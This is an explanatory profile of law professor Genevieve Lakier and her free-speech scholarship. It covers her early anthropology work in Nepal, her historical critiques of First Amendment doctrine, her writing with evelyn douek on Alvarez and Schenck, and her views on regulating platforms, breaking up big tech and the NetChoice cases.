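# Genevieve Lakier: career, free-speech scholarship and its bearing on platforms, algorithms and AI

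## Who is Genevieve Lakier, and how did she come to free-speech law?

Genevieve Lakier is a professor at the University of Chicago Law School who writes on the history and meaning of freedom of speech in the United States. She trained as an anthropologist and did her research in Nepal before she became a lawyer. Her faculty page, University of Chicago Law School's *Genevieve Lakier*, lists her subjects as the changing meaning of free speech, the role of legislatures in protecting it, and the fight over speech on social media platforms.

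Lakier's work bears on platforms and AI because almost any American law about what a platform must carry, remove or recommend, or about what an AI system may produce, is likely to face a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court relies heavily on history when it decides free-speech cases, and Lakier thinks it has much of that history wrong. In the abstract of a 2021 article, reproduced by Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression programme, she argues that the justices overlook the non-constitutional tools legislators have long used to promote speech, and so profess a laissez-faire principle that the Court "has never been able to sustain". If she is right, laws that regulate private power over speech are much less novel than their opponents suppose. The connection to AI is mostly indirect, since her list of publications includes no article devoted to generative AI.

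### The law in brief

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government at every level from abridging freedom of speech and of the press. It does not restrict private companies or individuals, a difference lawyers call the public/private distinction. A platform therefore does not violate the amendment by deleting a post, though a state might by ordering the deletion.

A content-based law treats speech differently because of its subject or message. A ban on political posters is content-based, while a size limit for all posters is not. Courts usually review content-based laws under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test. Low-value speech, such as obscenity or true threats, gets little or no protection. Lakier pointed out in an interview for UChicago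 News' *Law professor focused on ways in which First Amendment interplays with false information* that courts in most other countries use proportionality instead, weighing the interest in regulating against the interest in speaking, which leaves more room for laws on hate speech.

Another case that comes up often is Lochner v. New York (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Court gave up that approach in the 1930s, and "Lochner" became shorthand for courts using rights to defeat economic regulation. Critics now apply the name to First Amendment rulings that favour business, and Lakier makes her own version of that criticism.

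### Anthropology and Nepal

Lakier earned an AB from Princeton in 1997 and an MA from the University of Chicago in 2001, both in anthropology. For her doctorate she studied speech and symbolic expression in Nepal's student protest movement, with a Fulbright-Hays fellowship in 2003-2004. Nepal was then a young, unstable democracy. A popular movement had forced the king to accept multiparty politics in 1990, and the street remained one of the main places for political activity.

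Her chapter "Illiberal Democracy and the Problem of Law" (2007) is about that street politics. According to Sradda Thapa's book review in My Republica, *On contentious politics and democratization in Nepal*, the chapter describes how the new freedom to protest gave disadvantaged groups a way to seek political and social rights. Lakier's example is the Kamaiyas, bonded farm labourers who won in a few days of protest what their movement had failed to win in years. She concluded that, at least sometimes, "illiberal and coercive methods of protest proved necessary to achieve classically liberal ends". Thapa credits her with developing the term "illiberal rights".

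A second chapter, "After the Massacre" (2009), takes up secrecy and the press. The democratic government's press law of 1992 still kept newspapers from writing freely about the royal family. In June 2001, the massacre of the king and much of his family was met with widespread public anger and disbelief. Lakier argues that newspapers then discovered that what they published could help Nepalis see themselves as a nation, and that shared disbelief helped to build a national identity. The chapter appeared in a volume on censorship in South Asia that looks well beyond state censorship. A reviewer quoted on Indiana University Press's page for the book describes its subject as a larger domain of "cultural regulation".

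Lakier told UChicago News that as an anthropologist she was interested in what a democracy needs for a healthy public sphere, which she considers more or less the central question of First Amendment doctrine today. She drew this connection in hindsight, and she does not claim that any particular legal argument of hers came from her work in Kathmandu. In law, she wanted to recommend policies and help shape the rules, rather than observe and bear witness as anthropologists do.

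### Law school, clerkships and Chicago

Lakier was an Academy Scholar at Harvard's Weatherhead Center for International and Area Studies from 2006 to 2008, before starting at New York University School of Law, where she earned her JD in 2011. She clerked for Judge Leonard B. Sand of the federal trial court in Manhattan (2011-2012) and for Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey of the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals (2012-2013). In 2013 she returned to Chicago for a Bigelow Fellowship, a junior teaching post at the Law School. She received her anthropology PhD in 2014, after she had begun teaching law.

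When Lakier was looking for a teaching job, someone asked her why she was working on First Amendment law when it had no interesting questions left. She recalls that many senior scholars and litigators thought the same. She published "The Invention of Low-Value Speech" in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2015 and became an assistant professor that July. The Law School made her a full professor in July 2021, and she is also its Herbert and Marjorie Fried Teaching Scholar.

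### The Knight Institute year

Two months after that promotion, Lakier began a year as senior visiting research scholar at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates free-speech cases and sponsors research on the subject. UChicago News dates the position to 2022 and 2023, but the Institute's biography of her gives 2021-2022, and the dates of the events support the Institute's version.

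Modern First Amendment law assumes that the best remedy for harmful speech, including false speech, is more speech. When the Knight First Amendment Institute (2021) announced Lakier's appointment, it said her project would examine whether that assumption can hold in a fragmented and highly polarised public sphere, and what can be done if it can't. On the project's page, the institute also asks whether there are legal cures "that would not be worse than the disease". Lakier complained at the outset that the public debate over disinformation had hardly touched First Amendment doctrine and theory. She proposed to bring First Amendment scholars together with historians, sociologists and media studies scholars.

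She ran the year as five public discussions leading up to a symposium. The first, a roundtable called "Lies and Democracy", took place on September 24, 2021, with the writer Masha Gessen, the journalist Quinta Jurecic and the historian Sophia Rosenfeld. In *New Research Project Focuses on Lies and the Law*, Lakier called for papers on the status of false speech in society and under the Constitution, how to define a lie, structural regulation, lies by the government, and the deregulation of disclosure. The last three topics suggest how she was thinking, since none of them is about punishing a citizen for saying something untrue. The symposium, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Lies, Free Speech, and the Law* (2022), was held at Columbia on April 8. The institute published the essays in four sets starting that October, according to its research director, Glenn Bass (2022), who introduces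 the first four essays in *Knight Institute Publishes First Essays From Lies, Free Speech, and the Law*.

### What "Lies and the Law" argues

Lakier set out her own view in the introduction to the essays, *Lies and the Law* (2023). She starts with Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in a 1919 dissent that the best test of truth is an idea's power to win acceptance in the competition of the market. Lakier doubts it, at least for the market that First Amendment lawyers usually have in mind, which is open public debate. An idea can win there because it fits what its audience already assumes, or because people trust whoever is promoting it. Sheer repetition can do it. So can the fact that the idea gives people permission to do what they wanted to do anyway. Winning the public argument is therefore no evidence of truth. (Academic and scientific publishing is a different kind of market, she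 notes, since ideas there also have to meet standards of method.)

Judges protect a good deal of false speech because they fear what officials would do with the power to punish it. Lakier finds that fear "very well-justified" after a president who met criticism with accusations of "fake news", so she does not call for wider powers to punish lies.

In Lakier's account, the press, the scientific establishment, universities and professional bodies used to decide who was heard and which claims counted as respectable. They kept some valuable ideas out of circulation, and some of what everyone agreed on was wrong, but they limited disputes over basic facts and made it riskier for members of the elite to lie in public. Social media, the decline of elite authority and a populist distrust of experts have since weakened these institutions. Politicians and some judges and scholars now want government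 to take over their role. Her example is a law California had just enacted, which required discipline for doctors who gave patients COVID-19 information at odds with the "scientific consensus".

The argument depends heavily on this history, but not all of the essays Lakier introduces fully support it. The historian Sam Lebovic points out that some of the most powerful lies in American politics, about Vietnam and arms sales to Iran, came well before social media, when the gatekeepers were still strong. He blames the collapse of newspapers and a conservative political formation that has learned to exploit it. John Witt, looking back to the propaganda crisis of the First World War, puts more weight on the decline of unions, which once gave workers their own source of information and opinion.

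Lakier asks how far government may punish falsehood, and what else it may do to help truth along. On punishment, the contributors agree that no single rule can cover all lies and then disagree about what matters:

- Eugene Volokh looks at whether private institutions are able and motivated to rebut the lie.
- Mark Tushnet would be suspicious of broad bans but accept narrow ones, especially where the agency in charge has some other mission and need not keep finding lies to justify its existence.
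- Deborah Pearlstein wants evidence of a serious threat to core democratic interests that nothing else can remedy.

Lakier concludes that judges and legislators will have to do "something like a constitutional sociology", studying the setting in which a lie is told, the body that would police it, and the likely harm of acting and of doing nothing. She isn't sure courts are capable of this.

She is more ambitious on the second question. Several of the essays trace part of the trouble to existing law. Heidi Kitrosser shows how the Court's government-speech cases let political appointees discipline public scientists and economists for unwelcome findings. Wendy Wagner finds a similar weakness in administrative law, which lets appointees adjust the work of agency experts and lets well-funded industries dominate the comment process. Both propose firewalls to protect the experts. Lakier likes the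 idea, though she expects it to be hard to carry out because politics also shapes the laws that govern it. But she resists Lebovic's view that the important work lies outside law. Legal changes, such as looser limits on media ownership and weaker protection for unions, helped bring about the decline that he and Witt describe. She ends with the goal of a different "information economy" but gives little detail about what it would contain.

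So her answer to the institute's question is roughly that more speech is not enough by itself, and that bans are "at best a very partial solution". She takes the same middle position in the UChicago News interview, where she rejects both Montana's ban on TikTok and a libertarian refusal of all limits. She says that lies become dangerous when they become politically effective, and she calls that a democratic and institutional problem: "I don't think it's a technological problem." She also describes AI and social media as one more example of "how generative and ever changing our democracy is", though the editors supplied the words "AI and social media" in brackets.

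### A worked case: United States v. Alvarez

The leading case on how far the government may punish lies is United States v. Alvarez (2012). Xavier Alvarez, who sat on a California water board, had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made lies about military medals a crime, and the government argued that lies have no constitutional value. The Supreme Court struck the Act down, and many people have since taken the case to mean that the First Amendment protects lies, with a few narrow exceptions.

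Lakier disputes that reading in *Rereading Alvarez*, a 2022 post for the Knight Institute written with evelyn douek, a scholar of platform regulation who was at the institute in the same year as Lakier and now teaches at Stanford. Justice Anthony Kennedy's lead opinion refused to put all lies outside the First Amendment, but it also accepted that government may regulate lies that cause a "legally cognizable harm". Kennedy never defined the phrase, but his examples were defamation, fraud, perjury and lies to officials about matters within their jurisdiction. From these, Lakier and douek infer that the harms include damage to a person's reputation, finances or well-being, and damage to the working of government and the courts. Federal law already punishes lies on visa applications and in handgun purchases, and lies about the value of securities and the location of polling places.

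Lakier and douek find other limits in the case. The speaker must have lied knowingly or recklessly, because otherwise the law would deter honest people who might be mistaken from speaking. The law must also reach no further than the harm, whereas the Stolen Valor Act covered even lies that nobody believed. Congress later passed a new version covering people who lie with intent to benefit. And the government may never punish a "false" opinion. Lakier and douek apply these conditions to a Colorado proposal to forbid election officials from knowingly or recklessly lying about election procedures. Its sponsors dropped the provision after an apparent expert warned that it was unconstitutional. On their reading, it would very likely have survived a constitutional challenge because it addressed a real harm, covered only culpable lies, and was narrow.

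The Colorado example is persuasive, but some of the other extensions are less so. Lakier and douek say that lies about election outcomes threaten the same kind of harm as lies about where to vote. But a polling address is a single checkable fact, and a false one can keep someone from voting, whereas claims about who really won are hard to separate from political argument. Volokh's symposium essay, *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected?*, notes that five justices in Alvarez agreed that even lies about history, religion, the social sciences and the like are generally protected, and that the Court has not explained how far that protection extends. Lakier and douek concede that almost any lie can be political, including health misinformation.

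They also doubt that Alvarez will last, though they don't predict what the Court will do. Kennedy's opinion had only four votes, and by 2022 just two of those justices remained on the Court. Justice Elena Kagan had joined a separate opinion that gave lies less value and would have applied intermediate scrutiny, a test that a carefully drawn law can often pass. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have since complained, in libel cases, about the spread of falsehoods.

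### Rereading the First Amendment

The Alvarez post is one of six in *Rereading the First Amendment*, a series that Douek and Lakier published between May and October 2022. The series revisits cases that people cite as slogans and examines what the courts decided. Its opening post disputes the beliefs that the precedents are clear and the rules are fixed, with content moderation in mind. When a platform removes a post, one side invokes the First Amendment and the other replies, correctly, that it binds only government. When a platform leaves a post up, its defenders say that the speech is protected, as if that settled what a private company ought to do. Conservatives, who had long championed corporate speech rights, had become the chief critics of platform power, and liberals had begun defending that power when platforms used it against disinformation. Because both sides were changing their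 positions, Douek and Lakier expected the coming Supreme Court cases to depend more on politics than on precedent.

Other posts covered speech by foreigners (Bluman v. Federal Election Commission), transparency rules for platforms (Herbert v. Lando), and editorial discretion, the claimed right of a publisher or platform to choose and arrange the speech it carries. Another post, *Rereading Schenck v. United States*, grew into an article, *Falsely Shouting Fire* (2024).

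It is about Holmes's remark that free speech would not protect a man "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic". He made it in Schenck v. United States (1919), while upholding the convictions of two socialists who had sent some 15,000 leaflets against conscription to men called up for the army. Because the case is a disgrace, and because the Court replaced its test in Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), many free-speech advocates treat anyone who quotes the line as ignorant. Lakier and douek found, to their surprise, that the example is still good law. Justice William O. Douglas, about as protective of speech as any justice has been, endorsed it in Brandenburg, calling it speech "brigaded with action". Courts have since used it to explain why threats, harassment and bomb hoaxes lack protection.

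They distinguish persuasion from force. A leaflet against the draft can work only by convincing its readers, who have time to think, ask someone else and reject its argument. A false cry of fire is closer to force than to persuasion because it gives the audience no time to check anything, and it contributes almost nothing to public debate.

That is also why they object to most modern uses of the line. Senator Amy Klobuchar has compared the algorithmic amplification of misinformation to shouting fire in a crowded theatre, and others have said the same of letting Donald Trump back on Twitter. Lakier and douek call such comparisons "ridiculously reductive" because they assume that people reading a feed have no more choice than people in a theatre they believe is burning. Readers of vaccine misinformation can nearly always look elsewhere. In the post, they cite their own experience of reading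 many of Trump's tweets, which is weak evidence for a claim about how millions of people respond to a ranked feed. Lakier is also gloomier about audiences in her introduction to the essays, written the following year, where she describes them as susceptible to repetition and flattery. The two positions are only just compatible, since a person can be easy to mislead and still have had every chance to check.

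Some online speech would qualify even on their narrow reading, if the speaker had the required intent. They mention a congressional campaign manager who falsely tweeted, at the height of Hurricane Sandy, that people were about to lose power. They also mention rumours of a gunman at a boxing match in Brooklyn, some of them on social media, that set off a stampede.

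## What does she argue about the meaning and history of free speech?

In most of her academic articles, Lakier tries to show that something the Supreme Court treats as old and settled in free-speech law is fairly new. She has made this argument about the list of unprotected categories of speech, the rule against classifying speech by content, and the idea that free speech is only a right against government.

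### "The Invention of Low-Value Speech"

In United States v. Stevens (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against depictions of animal cruelty, which Congress had aimed at "crush videos" of people torturing small animals. The government had asked the Court to weigh the value of such speech against its harm to society. The Court called that idea "startling and dangerous" and relied on history instead. It held that a few kinds of speech lie outside the First Amendment because punishing them had never raised a constitutional problem. That formula came from Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire (1942), the case of a Jehovah's Witness who had called a city marshal a "damned Fascist".

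In a 2015 article, Lakier disputes the historical basis for making constitutional protection depend on how valuable a category of speech is. She argues that early American judges and legislators protected all speech, including the kinds courts now rank lowest, against prior restraint, which means stopping people from publishing. But once someone had spoken, the state could punish almost anything that seemed to threaten public order, including political speech. The same two rules applied to obscene books and political pamphlets.

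The present scheme arrived with the New Deal Court of the late 1930s and 1940s. Its justices had begun to protect speech strongly for the sake of democracy, but they did not want to give up order, civility and public morality, so they compromised by giving some categories of speech less protection. This required judges to rate the worth of speech, which the new doctrine otherwise barred, so the Court asserted, on almost no evidence, that the categories had always existed. Andrew Koppelman's blog post *The Invention of Low Value Speech* (2014) highlights her evidence that the Court in *Chaplinsky* borrowed from the Harvard professor Zechariah Chafee, who had made no historical claim.

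Other scholars have accepted much of this. Feldman (2017), in a response to the article, agrees that the theory has no root in the original understanding of the First Amendment. In his reply, *Out of Range* (2015), Frederick Schauer grants that obscenity, commercial speech, libel and fighting words have attracted First Amendment arguments for generations. Those are the categories people argue about most, but his subject is speech that is "patently uncovered", which poses a harder problem for her. Nobody thinks of the First Amendment when a court enforces a contract or punishes price-fixing, though contracts and price-fixing both consist of words.

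Lakier wants courts to drop the historical test. Norton (2015) writes in *How Do We Know When Speech is of Low Value?* that Lakier wants them to ask openly whether contested speech serves self-government, enlightenment and autonomy. Lakier writes that courts make such judgments anyway, and that hiding them "under the cloak of history" only makes them harder to understand.

This claim is harder to accept than her account of the history. A judge who dislikes some kind of speech will usually find it easier to call it worthless than to find an old tradition of banning it, so even an unreliable historical test may restrain judges a little. But a historical test can also loosen that restraint. *The Limits of Tradition* cites Vidal v. Elster (2024), in which the Court relied on history and tradition to uphold a content-based rule against registering trademarks that use a living person's name without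 consent.

### Equal treatment and equal opportunity

Gilbert, a town in Arizona, let political signs be larger and stay up much longer than signs directing people to an event. A small church that wanted to direct people to its services sued, and in 2015 it won. Enrique Armijo's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2017) explains why the case alarmed people. Lower courts had not been applying strict scrutiny to a content-based law if the government did not disapprove of the content. After Reed, a law that distinguishes between messages on its face is content-based, whatever the government's motive. Justices who agreed with the result warned that the rule could endanger securities regulation and product labelling. Armijo thought the alarm was overdone. But Mittal's *The "Supreme Board of Sign Review"* (2016) reported that within a year many courts were reading Reed as requiring them to strike down state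 and local laws, while others looked for a way around it.

In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert, Arizona* (2017), an article on the case of that name, Lakier described the rise of an "anticlassificatory" First Amendment, a label she borrowed from the law of racial equality. On the anticlassificatory view of equal protection, the government does wrong when it sorts people by race, so affirmative action is suspect for much the same reason as segregation. On the rival, antisubordinating view, the wrong is keeping some people in a second-class position, which a law may do even if it treats everyone identically. Laws that draw racial distinctions may help to undo that harm.

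*Imagining an Antisubordinating First Amendment* (*Columbia Law Review*, November 2018; listed as 2019 on the Law School's publication list) extends the comparison to speech. In the early and middle twentieth century, the winners of First Amendment cases tended to be civil rights groups, religious minorities and political outsiders. Now they are much more likely to be corporations and other powerful actors. Lakier attributes this shift to a change in what the Court means by equality, while some scholars blame the extension of free-speech rights to business and others blame an excessively libertarian Court.

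The Supreme Court has long held that free speech includes a right to speak on equal terms with others. Lakier argues that for much of the twentieth century, the Court considered people's real opportunities to speak. In Martin v. Struthers (1943), for example, it struck down a ban on going door to door with leaflets, noting that the method was essential to the "poorly financed causes of little people". The ban applied to rich and poor alike, but the rich had other ways to reach an audience. Since the 1970s the Court has mostly asked only whether the government treats speakers the same. In 2011 it struck down an Arizona law that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when privately funded opponents spent above a certain amount, even though those opponents could still spend as much as they liked.

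Lakier concludes that free-speech law should be given a different meaning, not made weaker or narrower. Her alternative is dangerous in election law because legislators write the rules for their own re-election. A rule against treating speakers differently is crude, but it makes it harder for incumbents to present a law that hurts their challengers as one that helps the poor.

### What was wrong with Lochner?

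The symposium that published the essay was largely about a complaint, shared by many American liberals, that judges were again overruling elected legislatures on economic policy, this time by using the First Amendment. Critics called this a new Lochner. The symposium's introduction, *The Search for an Egalitarian First Amendment* (Kessler and Pozen, 2018), lists the rulings behind the complaint. The Court had struck down limits on corporate election spending, a Vermont law restricting the sale of doctors' prescription records, and the fees that public-sector unions charged non-members.

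In *The First Amendment's Real Lochner Problem* (2020), Lakier traces the complaint to 1941, when the Court had been striking down state laws on free-speech grounds for only ten years. At first, the complaint covered nearly all judicial protection of speech. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought judges should uphold any speech law that a reasonable legislator could have passed. His side lost, and the New Deal Court deferred to legislatures on the economy but closely examined laws that restricted speech, because free speech keeps the democratic process working.

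Critics revived the complaint in a narrower form in the 1970s. In 1976 the Court struck down Virginia's ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. Two years later it protected a bank's right to spend money on a referendum about income tax. The critics said that advertising has nothing to do with politics, and that if a corporation can't speak, its managers and shareholders still can. They argued that judges were protecting economic freedom under the name of free speech.

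Lakier agrees with critics that businesses now use the First Amendment much as they once used freedom of contract, but she thinks these critics have misidentified the fault. Commercial and corporate speech addressed to the public can shape political attitudes, whatever the speaker's motive. The New Deal Court also did not deny speech protection just because money was involved. In 1945 it protected paid union organisers, and in 1952 it rejected the argument that films fell outside the First Amendment because making them was a large, profitable business. Lakier adds that today's courts defer too much to legislatures in some areas. Her main example is access to private property, where the owner's interest usually defeats the speaker's.

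She revisits early criticism of Lochner. Lawyers remember the dissent by Holmes, who thought the majority should have deferred to the New York legislature. Other critics, such as the legal scholar Roscoe Pound, thought the justices misunderstood freedom. A baker who badly needs his job can't really refuse a seventy-hour week, so a legal limit may make him freer. Pound accused the Court of holding "an academic theory of equality in the face of practical conditions of inequality".

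Lakier argues that modern courts mistakenly treat free speech as a negative right, a freedom from interference, and are concerned mainly with deliberate interference by government. As a result, the law protects owners' control over what other people say on their property, but does little for listeners or for people who own no property they can speak from. When a legislature limits powerful speakers to help weaker ones, courts treat the law as a restriction on speech and mostly ignore how it helps the weaker speakers.

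The Court's rulings on speech on private property show how the law changed. In 1946 the Court held that a company that owned a whole town could not stop a Jehovah's Witness from handing out literature on its pavements. It extended this protection to union pickets at a shopping centre in 1968, but had abandoned the extension by 1976. Lakier argues that the New Deal and Warren Courts saw free speech as a positive right to take part in forming public opinion, though they did not always enforce it well. A majority of the Court adopted the negative view only in the 1970s. Lakier credits Cass Sunstein with a similar diagnosis of constitutional law in 1987, but does not share his assumption that the features he identified are permanent.

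Lakier wants courts to treat free speech as a positive right that protects people against private as well as public power. This right would guarantee speakers and listeners a part in a public sphere that is diverse by race and class. Courts could instead shrink the First Amendment, as the diagnosis that it has grown too big implies, but that would do nothing for someone with no place to speak. Lakier admits that her approach would make many easy cases hard.

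It would also invite the complaint she set out to correct. Judges can tell whether a law forbids a leaflet much more easily than they can tell whether public debate is diverse enough, or whose property rights must be limited to make it so. A court that tried to decide these questions would be making economic policy on a large scale. A weaker version would avoid most of this trouble by having judges let legislatures try to redistribute opportunities to speak, rather than doing so themselves. In *Imagining*, Lakier describes the older cases as requiring substantive equality "or at least" permitting it, which leaves both versions open.

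### Seidman's objection

Louis Michael Seidman, a constitutional scholar at Georgetown, thinks projects like hers are a waste of effort. Seidman (2018) answers no to the title question of his paper for the same symposium, *Can Free Speech Be Progressive?* By "progressive" he means an active government that corrects unjust market outcomes and breaks down hierarchies of race, class and gender. He accepts that the First Amendment protected labour pickets in the 1930s and 1940s and civil rights demonstrators in the 1960s, but argues that it can't advance the progressive programme systematically unless American political culture is transformed.

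Seidman gives four reasons. American free-speech law takes existing property holdings as its starting point, and it equates freedom with government inaction. It is supposed to be neutral between progressives and their opponents, so it can't consistently help one side. It also depends on authoritative pronouncements, whereas progressives want open discussion. A clever lawyer can construct legal arguments that avoid these problems. Seidman sketches one that the existence of Fox News violates the First Amendment, but says opponents could defeat it "without breaking a sweat".

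Leslie Kendrick's *Another First Amendment* (2018) is gentler. Kendrick thinks free speech could serve equality in theory, since it can serve nearly any value, but doubts that American culture can make it do so.

Seidman's objection seriously weakens the remedy in the *Lochner* article, which requires judges to give up assumptions that most of the current justices show no sign of doubting. It weakens the history less, because if courts read the First Amendment differently before the 1970s, the features he lists are less fixed than he suggests. He also includes some of those features in his definition of free speech, and concedes that there may be "a kernel of truth" in the charge that this settles the question in advance. A reply published by First Amendment Watch objects that he reads the amendment in isolation from the rest of the Constitution. Lakier's next major article is about laws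 other than the Constitution that protect speech.

### Free-speech law outside the First Amendment

In Hudgens v. NLRB (1976), striking warehouse workers wanted to picket their employer's shop inside a mall. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment gave them no right to picket there because the mall was private. But it added that statutes or the common law might protect speech where the Constitution does not, and it sent the case back for a decision under federal labour law. In PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins (1980), students were collecting signatures at a California mall whose owner wanted them to leave. California's constitution gave them a right to stay, and the Court upheld that right over the owner's objections.

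In *The Non–First Amendment Law of Freedom of Speech*, Lakier (2021) uses the two cases to show that federal courts are not alone in protecting expression. Her title refers to the statutes, state constitutional rules and common law that protect it in ways the First Amendment does not require. She writes that legislators have passed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of such laws.

Lakier finds that legislatures did much more than courts to protect speech before the twentieth century. Historians usually say that speech had little legal protection in this period, and she agrees only about the courts. As industry concentrated economic power, legislators worried about how this would affect the press and the speech of less powerful people.

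Laws and proposals of this kind are easy to find. In the nineteenth century, several states made it a crime for employers to threaten workers over their votes, and California still forbids employers to control their employees' politics. After the Civil War, Congress debated for a generation whether to regulate the telegraph, because one company, Western Union, dominated the wires that newspapers depended on. Congress had already been helping the press since 1792, when it set newspaper postage at about a cent while a letter cost at least six.

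Lakier thinks laws like these rest on a different idea of free speech from the one in First Amendment cases, though lawyers often describe them as extra protection on top of a constitutional floor. In First Amendment cases, the Court takes a laissez-faire view, treating government as the main danger and telling it to leave the market in ideas alone. The legislators behind the other tradition saw private economic power as a danger too, and thought government had some responsibility for the state of public debate. They also left the meaning of free speech partly to voters, though the Court said in 1943 that fundamental rights "depend on the outcome of no elections".

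Lakier argues that the Court often reconciles the two traditions by implausibly denying that these laws affect any important speech interest. PruneYard illustrates this to some extent, since the justices rejected the owner's own free-speech claim partly because he could put up signs disavowing the students. Lakier wants judges to build doctrine on a fuller history.

Lakier's interest in legislation brings her closer to Seidman, despite their disagreement. He tells progressives to pursue their goals directly, and passing a statute is a direct way to do that. But a court committed to laissez-faire can strike the statute down, so its supporters still have to argue about the First Amendment, if only to defend it.

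A long record of legislation doesn't show that legislators can be trusted with speech. The post office that carried cheap newspapers also let Southern postmasters hold back abolitionist papers in the 1830s, and from 1873 federal law banned information about contraception from the mail. In 1943 the Postmaster General took away *Esquire* magazine's cheap postal rate, a benefit Congress had created, because he thought the magazine did not contribute to the public good. The Supreme Court stopped him in 1946. *Postal Subsidies for News and the "Unconstitutional Conditions" Doctrine*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, describes that ruling as in effect turning the neutrality of the early subsidies into constitutional law.

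Seidman concedes that, without a free-speech right, some states might outlaw progressive speech on Islam, abortion, gay rights and police abuse. Lakier does not propose giving up the right. But if legislatures get more power to regulate private speakers for the good of democracy, judges will need a way to distinguish laws that open up debate from laws that punish the majority's enemies. Her history does much more to show that legislatures have passed laws of the first kind than to help judges tell the two apart.

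### Neutrality and stalking

The usual safeguard is neutrality. Campbell (2022), in *The Emergence of Neutrality*, argued that courts adopted content neutrality only recently and that earlier law was organised around toleration. Lakier (2022), in *A Counter-History of First Amendment Neutrality*, replied that neutrality has always mattered in American free-speech law but has changed its meaning. If so, the version in Reed is one choice among several. Randy Kozel's *Content Under Pressure* (2022) finds that courts still accept content-based laws in many situations, and argues that the core of the doctrine is a ban on punishing viewpoints. Such a ban would prohibit many of the laws that majorities aim at their enemies, while leaving room for some of the laws Lakier defends.

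She returned to Stevens in *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking* (2025), written with douek. Billy Ray Counterman had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages, and Colorado convicted him of stalking. In 2023 the Supreme Court set the conviction aside because it did not meet the constitutional requirements for punishing threats. But Colorado's stalking law does not require a threat, so Lakier and douek say that the Court decided "an imaginary case". They and Eugene Volokh, whose views on regulating speech are fairly libertarian, had supported the state in a brief. Lakier and douek argue that stalking is wrong because it "violates basic social norms of privacy and consent". Helen Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025) refers to this passage in discussing how the law responds to fear.

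They trace the confusion partly to the Court's narrow reliance on history and tradition. Threats have long been punished, but stalking was not a named crime in America until California passed the first stalking law in 1990. A court that looks for old categories therefore has a reason to treat a stalker as someone who makes threats.

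## What does her work imply for regulating platforms, algorithms and AI?

Lakier's history of free speech implies that legislatures should have more room to regulate private power over speech than courts now give them. She is more cautious in her writing on platforms, where she mostly takes current law as given and asks what Congress could still do.

### Breaking up big tech

In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed breaking up Amazon, Facebook and Google. The federal government had last broken up a successful company in 1982, when AT&T agreed to be split. In *The Limits of Antimonopoly Law*, Lakier (2020) thought that Congress could lawfully break up the platforms, but that doing so would do little for public debate.

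Many of the things people dislike about platforms, such as disinformation, harassment and the trade in users' data, do not come from economic concentration. Antitrust law mostly doesn't reach business practices that don't harm competition, so a smaller Facebook could keep its rules on posts and its privacy policy. Lakier grants that competition might give users more leverage, since boycotts now fail partly because users have nowhere else to go. But people stay where their friends are, and if platforms make money by selling data to advertisers, a new platform will probably do it too. Breaking up Facebook wouldn't return advertising to local newspapers either, because Facebook without WhatsApp would still attract more of it than the Cleveland *Plain Dealer*.

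Guggenberger (2023), in *Moderating Monopolies*, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks market power is the core problem of online speech, because a few companies create "monocultures for communication" that are prone to systemic failure. In his view, most proposals on content moderation treat only symptoms. He and Lakier are partly discussing different harms. Concentration matters a great deal if one company's bad rule can silence someone almost everywhere. But harassment would be as easy on ten small platforms as on one big one, and most of Lakier's examples are harms of that sort.

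Warren also wanted platforms to treat their users without discrimination, as railways and telephone companies must. Lakier expected this duty to change more than a break-up would, but she also expected courts to strike it down. Unlike a telephone company, Google and Facebook constantly select and remove speech, and since the 1970s the Supreme Court has rarely let the government force companies that do this to carry speech they dislike. The main exception is Turner Broadcasting v. FCC (1997), which let Congress make cable companies carry local broadcast channels. The local cable company had a monopoly in 99 per cent of communities and could easily cut a station off from its viewers. No platform has that power, because a speaker it bans can post somewhere else. Lakier notes that the more competition Warren's break-up creates, the weaker the case for forced access becomes.

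She recommended subsidies for local newspapers, which raise no constitutional problem if they are viewpoint-neutral. She also wanted limits on what platforms do with their users' data, since people who fear surveillance say less. The obvious objection to such limits rests on Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the case about Vermont's law on prescription records. Lakier reads it narrowly, as a ruling against privacy laws that single out particular speakers, so a general law should survive.

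Her last proposal was laws against particular kinds of harmful speech. By 2020, 46 states had made it a crime to distribute sexual images of people without their consent, and Vermont's highest court had upheld that state's version. Lakier wanted such laws to be narrow, because so many people speak online that enforcement is costly and officials can single out unpopular speakers. She admits that all her proposals are modest, and writes that "Perhaps it is First Amendment law that ultimately has to change", rather than the ambitions of regulators. She returned to non-discrimination duties in a 2022 book chapter, "The Limits of Antidiscrimination Law in the Digital Public Sphere".

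### Are platforms editors?

A legislature's power to tell a platform what to carry depends a good deal on what judges think a platform resembles. The law blog Balkinization (2018) summarises an early exchange in which Heather Whitney criticised courts for comparing search engines to newspapers. Lakier agreed that the comparison was clumsy and suggested cable providers as a closer match, but she didn't want judges to give up analogies, because good ones restrain them. The choice of analogy matters because government can sometimes make a cable company carry a channel but can almost never make a newspaper print an article. The cable analogy doesn't support Warren's proposal, though, because on Lakier's own account platforms lack the control that justified the cable rule.

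The question became urgent in 2021, when Texas and Florida passed laws to stop what their supporters saw as censorship of conservatives. According to Langvardt and Rozenshtein's *The platforms should win the NetChoice content moderation cases*, Texas barred large platforms from restricting content because of its viewpoint, and Florida barred most moderation of "journalistic enterprises" and of speech by or about candidates during a campaign. Industry trade groups sued. A federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, but another, the Fifth Circuit, upheld the Texas law in 2022. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote that the Supreme Court had never made editorial discretion a special category of protected expression.

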